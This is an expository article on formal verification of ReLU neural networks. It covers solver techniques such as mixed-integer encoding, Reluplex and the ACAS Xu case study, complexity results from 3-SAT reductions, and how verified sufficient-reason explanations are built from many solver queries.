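# Why verified explanations of neural networks are limited by the speed of verification

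## What a verifier proves and what a verified explanation is

Neural network verification is the search for mathematical proofs about what a trained network does. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the network's output has a stated property for every input in a region. The region normally contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot cover it. Researchers have mostly used verifiers to check that small disturbances of an image cannot change its label, or that a controller never issues a dangerous command. More recently, they have also used them to explain single decisions. Each explanation consists of a part of the input, such as a set of pixels, and a proof that this part is enough to determine the output. The verifier's speed limits how small these explanations can be and how large a network they can be computed for.

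### Networks, scores and queries

Most research on verified explanations concerns feed-forward networks with ReLU activations. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function. The layer turns an input vector x into Ax + b and then applies the activation function to the result. ReLU(z) = max(0, z) keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no activation function. The network feeds the output of each layer into the next.

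Bollig gives a network with three hidden neurons that computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the output is the larger of the two inputs. Bollig then keeps the structure and changes the weights to ordinary decimals. The new network returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It looks like a slightly inaccurate maximum. Three samples are not enough to tell how inaccurate it can become over, say, all inputs between 0 and 100, but a verifier can answer questions of this kind.

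A classifier has one output score, or logit, per class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The useful quantity for a proof is the margin between that class and its closest rival. If the network assigns class c to the input x, the margin at some other input x' is

min over i ≠ c of ( f_c(x') − f_i(x') ).

As long as this number is positive, the network still predicts c at x'.

A query to a verifier consists of a network f, a region Ω(x) around an input x, and a property P. In *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), the question is whether f(x') satisfies P for every x' in Ω(x). The paper's example is an image of a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Each pixel may vary independently by up to 0.05 (the radius of the region, usually written ε), and P requires the margin of class 7 to stay positive. For a network that outputs a single number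 instead of classes, P can be an upper limit on that number or a limit δ on how far it may drift from its original value.

The verifier can report that the property is proved, return a counterexample (an input in the region that violates the property), or report that the result is unknown. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) encodes these answers as 1, −1 and 0. Much of the literature instead phrases the query as a search for a violating input, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property is proved and "satisfiable" means that a counterexample exists.

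Outsiders can check a counterexample much more easily than a proof, since they only have to run the network on it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field's annual competition uses this check when two tools disagree. The organisers accept a reported violation if and only if its counterexample is valid. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for an answer of "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

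The heavy penalty protects soundness. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a proof or a counterexample. PyRAT's developers describe their tool, one of the competitors, as complete for ReLU networks in this sense, but the competition sets a time limit on every query. De Palma and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a deadline sometimes has to answer "unknown". Deadlines are routine because the worst-case time for a query grows exponentially.

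### Sufficient reasons

An explanation built from queries starts from one input x and its output. Let S be a set of input features, for instance some of the pixels. S is a sufficient reason for the output if the following holds:

for all x' in Ω(x): if x'ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S, then P holds at x'.

A set S is sufficient if the property holds as long as the features in S keep their original values, whatever values the other features take within the region. Such a set is also called an abductive explanation or a robust explanation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) notes that checking whether a given S is sufficient is itself a verification query. Fixing some features only replaces the region with a slice of it.

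Bollig lists a fairness property with nearly the same form as a sufficient reason. It requires that any two loan applicants who agree on every feature in a set K receive the same decision, whatever their gender or ethnicity. K has to suffice for all applicants in the region, whereas a sufficient reason concerns one input.

The set of all features is always sufficient, because fixing every feature leaves nothing to vary, but it explains nothing. Small sets are more useful, and "small" has two meanings. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any one feature makes it insufficient, and minimum if no sufficient reason has fewer features. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three features in which {x₂, x₃} is sufficient but neither x₂ nor x₃ is sufficient alone, so the pair is minimal. It is not minimum, because {x₁} is also sufficient. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in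 *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, call these subset-minimal and cardinally-minimal, and observe that most methods for neural networks provide only the first, which is weaker and easier to achieve.

Their definition of subset-minimal requires that no smaller subset of S is sufficient, while other authors only require that removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. The two definitions are equivalent because adding features to a sufficient reason shrinks the slice that the proof has to cover, so any set containing a sufficient reason is also sufficient. If a smaller subset of S were sufficient, then removing any one feature outside that subset from S would still leave a sufficient set.

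### An example small enough to check by hand

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, introduced a toy network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x, y) = ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y).

In Wang and colleagues' example, x is the distance to an approaching aircraft, y is its angle of approach, and the output f is a steering angle. The region is x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. Both 2x + 3y and x + y are positive throughout this region, so neither ReLU changes its input and the network reduces to f = x + 2y. The output therefore ranges from exactly 6 to 16, which satisfies the property they checked, that it stays below 20. A stricter property, "f is at most 9", distinguishes between the two inputs.

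Take the input (4, 1), where f = 6. There are four sets of features that might explain why the output respects the limit.

| Held fixed | Still varying | Exact range of f | Is f at most 9 throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | x in [4, 6], y in [1, 5] | 6 to 16 | no; counterexample (6, 5) |
| x = 4 | y in [1, 5] | 6 to 14 | no; counterexample (4, 5) |
| y = 1 | x in [4, 6] | 6 to 8 | yes, proved |
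| x = 4 and y = 1 | nothing | 6 | yes, trivially |

So {y} is a sufficient reason and {x} is not. {y} is minimal, because dropping y leaves the empty set, which is not sufficient. It is also minimum, because no non-empty set is smaller. The low angle explains why the output stays under the limit, and the distance does not matter within the region.

The explanation depends on the region chosen. If x can range up to 8 instead of 6, the input (8, 1) gives f = 10, so {y} no longer suffices. If x still stops at 6 but y is restricted to values between 1 and 1.5, f cannot exceed 9, so the empty set suffices. Early work let the free features take any value. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider this overly lenient in some cases, with explanations too coarse to be useful, and like most recent authors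 they work with a radius ε. The proof then doesn't cover inputs beyond the radius. It also doesn't show that the label is right, since a misclassified image has sufficient reasons too.

### The contrast with heuristic attribution

The most widely used explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, work differently. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input and takes importance scores from that model. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the features, and the worth of a set of features is the network's average output when those features keep their values and the rest vary. A feature's score is its average contribution to that worth as features are added to the set one by one.

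Suppose that x and y in the toy network vary independently and uniformly over their ranges. The average output is then 11, and the output at (4, 1) is 6. SHAP divides the difference of −5 into −1 for x and −4 for y, so y ranks first, which agrees with the proof. If the limit were 7 instead of 9, {y} would no longer be a sufficient reason, because f reaches 8 when x varies. The SHAP scores would stay the same, because they are based on averages, which do not bound the worst case over a region.

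SHAP can also rank features wrongly. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two binary features. If the first feature is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone is a sufficient reason for the output, and the second is irrelevant. The average output is 3/4 with neither feature fixed, 1 with only the first fixed, 5/4 with only the second fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Fixing the first feature therefore changes the average by +1/4 if done before fixing the second, and by −1/4 if done after. For the second feature, the corresponding changes are +1/2 and 0. SHAP averages each feature's two changes, so it gives the first feature a score of 0 and the irrelevant second feature a score of 1/4.

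This model is a tiny regression tree, so it proves that the failure can happen but does not show how often it happens in trained networks. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the failure to using averages as the worth of a set, not to Shapley values as such, and propose replacing the averages with a measure based on sufficient reasons.

Some related heuristics return a set of features instead of scores. Bassan and colleagues tested two of them, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The sets that Anchors returned were truly sufficient in 25%, 3% and 17% of cases respectively, and those from SIS in 22%, 0% and 6%. Both tools judge a set by sampling, and Anchors aims for a prediction that nearly always holds, so these results do not show that it missed its own target. They do show that sets judged by sampling often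 fail to guarantee the prediction when a network has hundreds of free inputs.

The verified explanations in the same experiment were sufficient every time, as they must be if the verifier is sound. They were also slow to compute, taking about six and a half hours per traffic sign image with the standard verified method, compared with 0.14 seconds for Anchors. The heuristics were not always faster, though. On MNIST, SIS took 323 seconds on average, compared with 208 for the verified method.

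### An explanation as a bundle of queries

The hours are spent answering queries. Confirming that a set of k features is a minimal sufficient reason takes k + 1 queries: one to prove that the set is sufficient, and one for each feature to find a counterexample showing that the set is no longer sufficient when that feature may also vary. For {y} in the toy network, this means two queries, whose answers are both in the table. For an explanation of 200 pixels it means 201, and finding the explanation takes at least as many. Bassan's key concern in the lecture slides *Formal XAI* is that each query is already NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and that even a minimal explanation requires a number of queries proportional to the number of features.

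A better search could reduce the number of queries, but it could not avoid the difficulty of answering them, because any program that quickly returned minimal sufficient reasons would also be a fast complete verifier for such queries. Suppose we give the program an input that has the property P and a region around that input. If P holds throughout the region, the only minimal sufficient reason is the empty set, so the program returns it. If P fails somewhere in the region, the empty set is not sufficient, so the program returns a nonempty set. Checking whether the answer is empty therefore shows whether P holds throughout the region.

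Users can make verified explanations easier to obtain by accepting ones that are larger than necessary, choosing a smaller region, or training networks about which queries are easy to answer. The thesis to be tested is that, without such a concession, a verified explanation can be no easier to obtain than the answers to the queries that make it up.

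## How solvers decide a query, and why the cost can grow exponentially

ReLUs make a query hard. Without them, the network would be one linear function. As Bollig notes, verification then reduces to linear programming, the problem of satisfying a set of linear equations and inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. A ReLU consists of two linear pieces, one on each side of zero. Exact solvers rely on this, because once they have decided which piece applies at every ReLU, only a linear program remains.

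### Two neurons, four linear programs

Take the network

g(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y),

where x and y both vary between −1 and 1. A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it returns zero. Both x + y and x − y range from −2 to 2, so both ReLUs are unstable and there are four patterns to consider. The lines x + y = 0 and x − y = 0 are the diagonals of the square of possible inputs. Each pattern therefore covers one of four triangles, and g is linear on each triangle.

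| ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(x − y) | Triangle | g there | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | right | 2x | 2, for example at (1, 0) |
| active | inactive | top | x + y | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | bottom | x − y | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | left | 0 | 0 |

The exact maximum of g is 2, so the property "g is at most 2" is true, and (1, 0) is a counterexample to "g is at most 1.9". A solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, but to prove a property it has to cover all four triangles.

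With k unstable ReLUs there are at most 2^k patterns, which is 1,024 for ten unstable ReLUs and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. Stable ReLUs don't increase this count. In the steering-angle example above, both ReLUs were active throughout the region, so k was 0 and solving one linear problem was enough to decide the query.

Some patterns may contain no inputs. Ten straight lines cut a plane into at most 56 pieces, so a network with two inputs and one layer of ten neurons has at most 56 patterns to check, not 1,024. This reduction disappears when hundreds of pixels vary, because nearly every pattern can then contain an input.

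### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used one such variable for each unstable ReLU. Let z be the ReLU's input, h its output, and l and u a lower and an upper bound on z within the region, with l < 0 < u. The encoding consists of four inequalities and a binary variable a:

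- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

If a = 0, the third line becomes h ≤ 0. Together with h ≥ 0, this gives h = 0, and since h ≥ z, z cannot be positive. If a = 1, the fourth line becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and since h ≥ 0, z cannot be negative. For the neuron with input x + y in the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the two lines with a become h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 2(1 − a).

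A mixed-integer solver searches by branch and bound. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that allows everything the network can do and some things it can't. If this relaxation contains no violation, the solver has proved the property without trying any cases. Otherwise it picks one a, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and repeats the process on both copies.

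Tighter values of l and u make the relaxation more accurate and show that some ReLUs are stable and need no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on an MNIST digit classifier. When they computed the bounds for the small region around each image, a query took 3.5 seconds on average and the search solved about two linear programs. When they computed the bounds once for all valid images, the average rose to 58 seconds and 650 linear programs, not counting the hour spent computing those bounds.

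They also compared networks of different sizes. All the queries in this table let each pixel of an MNIST image vary by 0.1.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Rival labels excluded by bounds (average) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 of 9 | 3.5 s |
| Same architecture, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 of 9 | 136 s |
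| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 of 9 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, trained for provable robustness by another method | 500 | 298 | 0 of 9 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same number of parameters, but one took almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The large network has ten times as many ReLUs as the adversarially trained one but took a third as long. Parameter count is a poor predictor of verification time because a stable ReLU adds no branches to the search, however many weights feed into it.

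The number of unstable ReLUs is a better but imperfect guide to solving time, since the solver took longest on the smallest network. The bounds never excluded a rival label for that network, so the solver always had to consider all nine. It also reached the 1,200-second limit on about 16% of the images, so the average understates the time needed to finish every search.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

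Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine a search over true-or-false choices with a specialised procedure for a theory such as linear arithmetic. A general SMT solver can treat each ReLU as an either-or choice, but it may then have to check the patterns of choices one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided much of this checking by building ReLUs into the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs.

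The simplex method keeps a current value for every variable. It repeatedly corrects values that are out of bounds while keeping the linear equations satisfied. Reluplex has two variables for each neuron, the input z and the output h, and temporarily allows h to differ from ReLU(z). When all values are within their bounds but some h still differs from ReLU(z), Reluplex changes either z or h to match the other, then corrects whatever this disturbs.

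Katz and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The query is whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The equations are z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and output = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂). The solver starts with every variable set to 0.

1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal h₁ + h₂, so Reluplex raises h₁ to 0.5.
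3. Now h₁ is 0.5 but ReLU(z₁) is 0. Reluplex repairs the pair by raising z₁ to 0.5.
4. The equations then require x = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5. Since ReLU(−0.5) = 0 = h₂, everything fits.

Reluplex has found the input 0.5 without splitting into cases. If no such input exists, repairs alone may go on forever, each one undoing another. The implementation therefore splits on a ReLU after repairing it five times. One branch assumes z ≤ 0 and the other z ≥ 0.

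Each assumption tightens the bounds on other variables, which can make more ReLUs stable. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. When the bounds contradict each other, Reluplex identifies which split caused the contradiction and returns to it, skipping later splits that played no part.

The implementation uses floating-point arithmetic, because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. It regularly measures the accumulated rounding error and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee soundness, so the program could in principle report a false proof even though the underlying method is sound.

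### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's original lookup table is more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system picks the option with the lowest score.

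The table shows eight of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked. The times are totals over all networks for which Reluplex finished.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 h |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 h |
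| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 h |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 h |
| Intruder near, coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 h |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 h |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
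| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 h |

The 35 counterexamples showed acceptable behaviour, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The counterexample in the last row was a real error. It confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

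The 41 proofs in the top row needed about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 patterns that 300 ReLUs could form, but each proof still took 2.7 hours on average. General-purpose solvers did worse than Reluplex on eight simpler queries with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight in 2 to 93 seconds, the commercial mixed-integer solver Gurobi answered three, and none of the four SMT solvers answered more than two. Gurobi was quick when it didn't need to split and timed out whenever it did.

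Larger regions took much longer to verify. Katz and colleagues chose five inputs to one of the networks and asked whether the advice stays the same when every input value may shift by up to δ. For one of the five, Reluplex proved this in 6 seconds at δ = 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1, which is over 2,000 times as long as at 0.01.

Freeing a feature also enlarges the region, which can turn stable ReLUs into unstable ones but never the reverse. A smaller explanation leaves more features free in its queries, so the solver may have to consider more cases.

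### What later solvers added

Marabou 2.0, a newer solver descended from Reluplex, uses a procedure called DeepSoI, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) summarise in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time, whereas DeepSoI adds up how far all the ReLU constraints are from holding and tries to reduce the total. If the total reaches zero, the current values describe a real run of the network.

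NeuralSAT adapts conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for true-or-false formulas. When NeuralSAT finds that a combination of ReLU states is impossible, it records the combination and never tries it again. In the two-neuron example, suppose the query is whether any input makes g greater than 1. If both ReLUs are inactive, g is 0, so the solver records that at least one must be active. Whenever it later assumes that one is inactive, it can conclude that the other is active. In a network with many more unstable ReLUs, recording a conflict between two of them rules out a quarter of all patterns.

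Most of the fastest current verifiers still split on ReLUs, but they replace the linear program in each branch with bounds that are faster to compute. Wang and colleagues' tool ReluVal had already used bounds to check ACAS Xu properties much faster than Reluplex. All of these techniques reduce the number of cases a solver visits in practice, but none removes the exponential worst case, and there is strong evidence that no technique can.

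### Why every complete verifier has hard queries

The evidence comes from 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in polynomial time on all formulas, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Katz and colleagues showed how to translate these formulas into verification queries, so a fast complete verifier would give us a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

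Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found an error in this translation. A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, while a logical variable is only true or false. Katz and colleagues had added a small group of neurons meant to allow only values close to 0 or 1, but it also allows every value in between. Sälzer and Lange corrected the construction and simplified it to a single hidden layer.

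Their simplified network has one input xᵢ for each of the n variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For every variable it computes

ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2),

which is the distance between xᵢ and 1/2. This distance reaches its maximum of 1/2 only when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. For every clause the network computes ReLU(1 − s), where s adds up xᵢ for each variable in the clause and 1 − xᵢ for each negated one. With inputs of 0 and 1, this is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. The output is the sum of the variable terms minus the sum of the clause terms.

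The output can therefore reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and the assignment satisfies every clause. Sälzer and Lange illustrate their original construction with the formula

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

The single-layer version of this formula has 11 ReLUs. Setting X₁ and X₂ to true and the others to false gives an output of 2, which is n/2, so this assignment satisfies the formula. Setting all four to false violates the clause "X₀ or X₁ or X₂" and gives an output of 1. In general, the property "the output stays below n/2" holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, and a counterexample is a satisfying assignment.

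The search for a counterexample is also no harder than 3-SAT, apart from a polynomial factor. Given the right on-off pattern of the ReLUs, a single linear program finds the violating input, just as one row of the four-case table is enough to find (1, 0). Since the search is also at least as hard as 3-SAT, it is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange also conclude that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because that limits the number of patterns too.

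A correct pattern is a short proof that a counterexample exists, but there is no known way to prove as briefly that none exists. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) classifies several robustness questions of this kind as co-NP-complete. Most computer scientists expect that, for such problems, some true statements have no short proof. Calling something a sufficient reason means claiming that no counterexample exists, so the proof may be long as well as hard to find.

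### Narrow networks, few inputs and approximate answers

The search can remain hard even for small or simple networks. Sälzer and Lange showed that it is still NP-hard when the weights and biases can take only three values (a negative number, zero and a positive number). Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved that it is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer, if the number of layers can grow. With one neuron per layer it takes polynomial time, and the cases of two and three neurons are open.

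Their construction encodes an assignment as a single base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, the assignment true, false, true becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64, or about 0.453. The network extracts the digits one after another, so it uses depth where the single-layer construction uses width. A preliminary part of the network outputs zero only near the 2^n numbers that are valid codes, which prevents other inputs from being treated as assignments.

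This result applies directly to explanations. A query that fixes all features but one at their original values is a query about a network with one input, and even that can be hard if the network is deep enough.

For networks of fixed depth, the number of varying inputs matters more. A network with ℓ layers, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d varying inputs has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons (ℓ = 3), the formula gives about 10,000 pieces for one varying input and 10^20 for five. A verifier can check every piece, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) showed that this method is essentially the best possible in the worst case. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT has no algorithm faster than exponential.

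Even an approximate answer can also be hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) considers the smallest change to an input that alters the predicted label, measured as the sum of the changes to all features. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always give a lower bound on this change that is within a factor of about ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.

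Froese and colleagues proved that approximating a network's maximum output within any factor is NP-hard, because any such approximation would distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, and that is already hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends a related result to certain smooth activation functions, so the difficulty is not limited to ReLUs. For some networks, then, every fast and sound method must return bounds far from the true maximum.

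### Worst cases and ordinary queries

If P and NP differ, these theorems rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every query. They don't show that most queries are hard, or that any particular trained network is hard to verify. Tjeng and colleagues' fastest network had 121 unstable ReLUs on average, which allows more than 10^36 patterns. Yet the solver needed no search for at least half of the images. Weng and colleagues' fast method gave bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact values on small networks, although their theorem shows that no such guarantee is possible in general.

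*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proved that small random changes to a network's parameters do not make exact verification fast on average. This counts against a natural explanation for the gap, that hard networks need very precisely chosen weights, which training would never produce. The explanation has a precedent in the simplex method, which can take exponential time on specially constructed problems but becomes fast on average after small random changes to the numbers in them.

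Soltanalian translates a formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause, whose maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. The proof uses formulas that either are fully satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses violated by every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard, and the difference between their networks' maximum outputs grows in proportion to m. The effect of random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 on every weight and bias also grows with m, but it is smaller than this difference. The noise therefore changes the correct answer with a probability of at most e^(−m/8), and the noisy networks remain as hard as the originals.

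The theorem excludes one general reason for optimism, but it still starts from networks designed to be hard. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify. Only measurements can show whether they are. In measurements on ACAS Xu and MNIST, verification times range from seconds to days for networks with a few hundred to a few thousand ReLUs. A user verifying one property may have an easy query, but an explanation depends on many queries, and the input and the features to be freed determine which ones.

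## How an explanation is assembled from many solver calls

The standard way to find a sufficient reason is to start with every feature fixed and free the features one at a time. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, applied this procedure, the deletion algorithm, to neural networks:

1. Put every feature in the explanation.
2. Take the next feature and ask the verifier whether the property still holds when this feature varies together with all the features freed so far.
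3. If the verifier proves the property, leave the feature free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation.
4. Continue until every feature has had one turn.

In the steering-angle network example, the input is (4, 1) and the property is "f is at most 9". If we test x first, f stays between 6 and 8 while only x varies, so the verifier proves the property and x is left out of the explanation. When y varies as well, the verifier finds the counterexample (6, 5), so y stays fixed. The explanation after these two queries is {y}.

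### Why one pass is enough

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) illustrates the algorithm on an input with nine features. The verifier frees features 1, 2 and 3, finds counterexamples for 4 and 5, frees 6 and 7, finds a counterexample for 8, and frees 9. The explanation is {4, 5, 8}, which is sufficient because the last successful query let exactly the other six features vary.

The explanation is also minimal. The counterexample for feature 4 changes only features 1 to 4. By the end, features 6, 7 and 9 are free too, so freeing feature 4 would give a larger region that still contains the old counterexample. The same reasoning applies to features 5 and 8. Enlarging a region never makes a false property true, so a feature that the algorithm had to keep cannot become unnecessary later.

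The finished explanation therefore rests on one proof, plus one counterexample for each feature in it. The earlier proofs only guided the search. The counterexamples are also useful because each shows a change to the input that changes the output. For a handwritten 1, Wu and colleagues' tool VeriX showed which pixels of the explanation rule out an 8, which a 5 and which a 2. If the verifier returns "unknown", VeriX keeps the feature fixed, so the explanation is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

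One pass is enough only if the guarantee is absolute. Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee, that the output stays the same with a probability of at least, say, 70% when the free features vary at random. Freeing a feature can then raise the probability. Suppose that a and b are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and that the output is 1 except when a = 1 and b = 0. For the input (1, 1), the output stays the same with probability 50% if only a is fixed, but 75% if neither is. A deletion algorithm that tries to free b first has to keep it fixed, because the probability would drop to 50%. It then frees a and returns {b}, even though the empty set meets the 70% target.

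Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find minimal probabilistic explanations for single decisions of neural networks, even when the probabilities are computed over a finite dataset.

### The order of the features

Ignatiev and colleagues tried to free the pixels of MNIST digits in order from the top left to the bottom right. The explanations consisted mostly of lower pixels, because the algorithm had already freed the upper ones. When they started with the pixels far from the centre, or with the dark pixels, they got different explanations of the same decisions. All the explanations were sufficient and minimal. The pixels in an explanation therefore depend on the search order as well as on the network.

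The order in which the algorithm tries to free the pixels also affects the size of the explanation. Suppose the predicted class leads by 10 points, and letting each of four pixels vary can reduce this lead by 6, 3, 3 and 3 points respectively. If the algorithm frees the 6-point pixel first, it can free only one more, because 6 + 3 + 3 exceeds 10, so it has to keep two pixels. If it starts with the 3-point pixels, it can free all three and has to keep only the 6-point pixel.

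In a network without hidden layers, the features' contributions do add up like this. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) show in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that sorting the features by importance then yields a minimum explanation in polynomial time. In deeper networks the effects of features depend on each other, so sorting is only a heuristic.

VeriX estimates a pixel's importance by setting it to zero or inverting it and measuring how the predicted class's score changes. It then frees the least important pixels first. This order gave explanations averaging 181 pixels for MNIST, compared with 294 for random orders. The difference was smaller for traffic signs, at 357 pixels compared with 384.

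Its successor, VeriX+, uses an estimate that matches the query more closely (Wu, Li and colleagues, *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, 2026). For each pixel, it computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that pixel varies by ε, then puts the pixels with the highest bounds first. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, the new order reduced the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356. On a fully connected MNIST network, it reduced the average only from 187 to 180.

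### Fewer queries through batches

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the deletion algorithm needs 784 queries. Each query can require several solver calls. VeriX compares the predicted class with each other class separately. With ten classes, that takes up to nine calls per query and 7,056 per image.

VeriX+ avoids some of these calls by checking the highest-scoring rival label first. If the free pixels can change the label at all, they can probably change it to that rival, and once the solver finds such a change it can skip the others. Proving that the label can't change still requires checking all nine rivals. This ordering alone cut the average time for the convolutional traffic-sign network from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds.

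Freeing many features at once saves more solver calls. A proof for a large region covers every part of it, so one successful query can free a batch of features. When features are tested in a good order, most of the proofs come early and most of the counterexamples late. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) therefore uses binary search to find the next feature that has to stay fixed.

VeriX+ splits the list of features in half and tries to free the first half. If that works, it tries to free the second half as well. Whenever a half fails, VeriX+ splits it again, if necessary down to single features. It finds the same explanation as the deletion algorithm would if it processed the features in the same order, because a batch succeeds exactly when each of its features would have succeeded in turn.

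Batching reduces the number of queries when explanations are small. For 784 pixels, this method needs two queries if the explanation is empty and fewer than 30 if it contains one pixel. If every pixel has to stay, Wu and colleagues' formula gives 1,295 queries, many more than the deletion algorithm needs.

VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, a 2004 algorithm for finding conflicting constraints. QuickXplain starts in the same way, but if it cannot free the first half, it tries the second half before looking inside the first, so the order changes as it goes. If it can free neither half as a whole, it searches the first half while the second stays fixed, and then searches the second.

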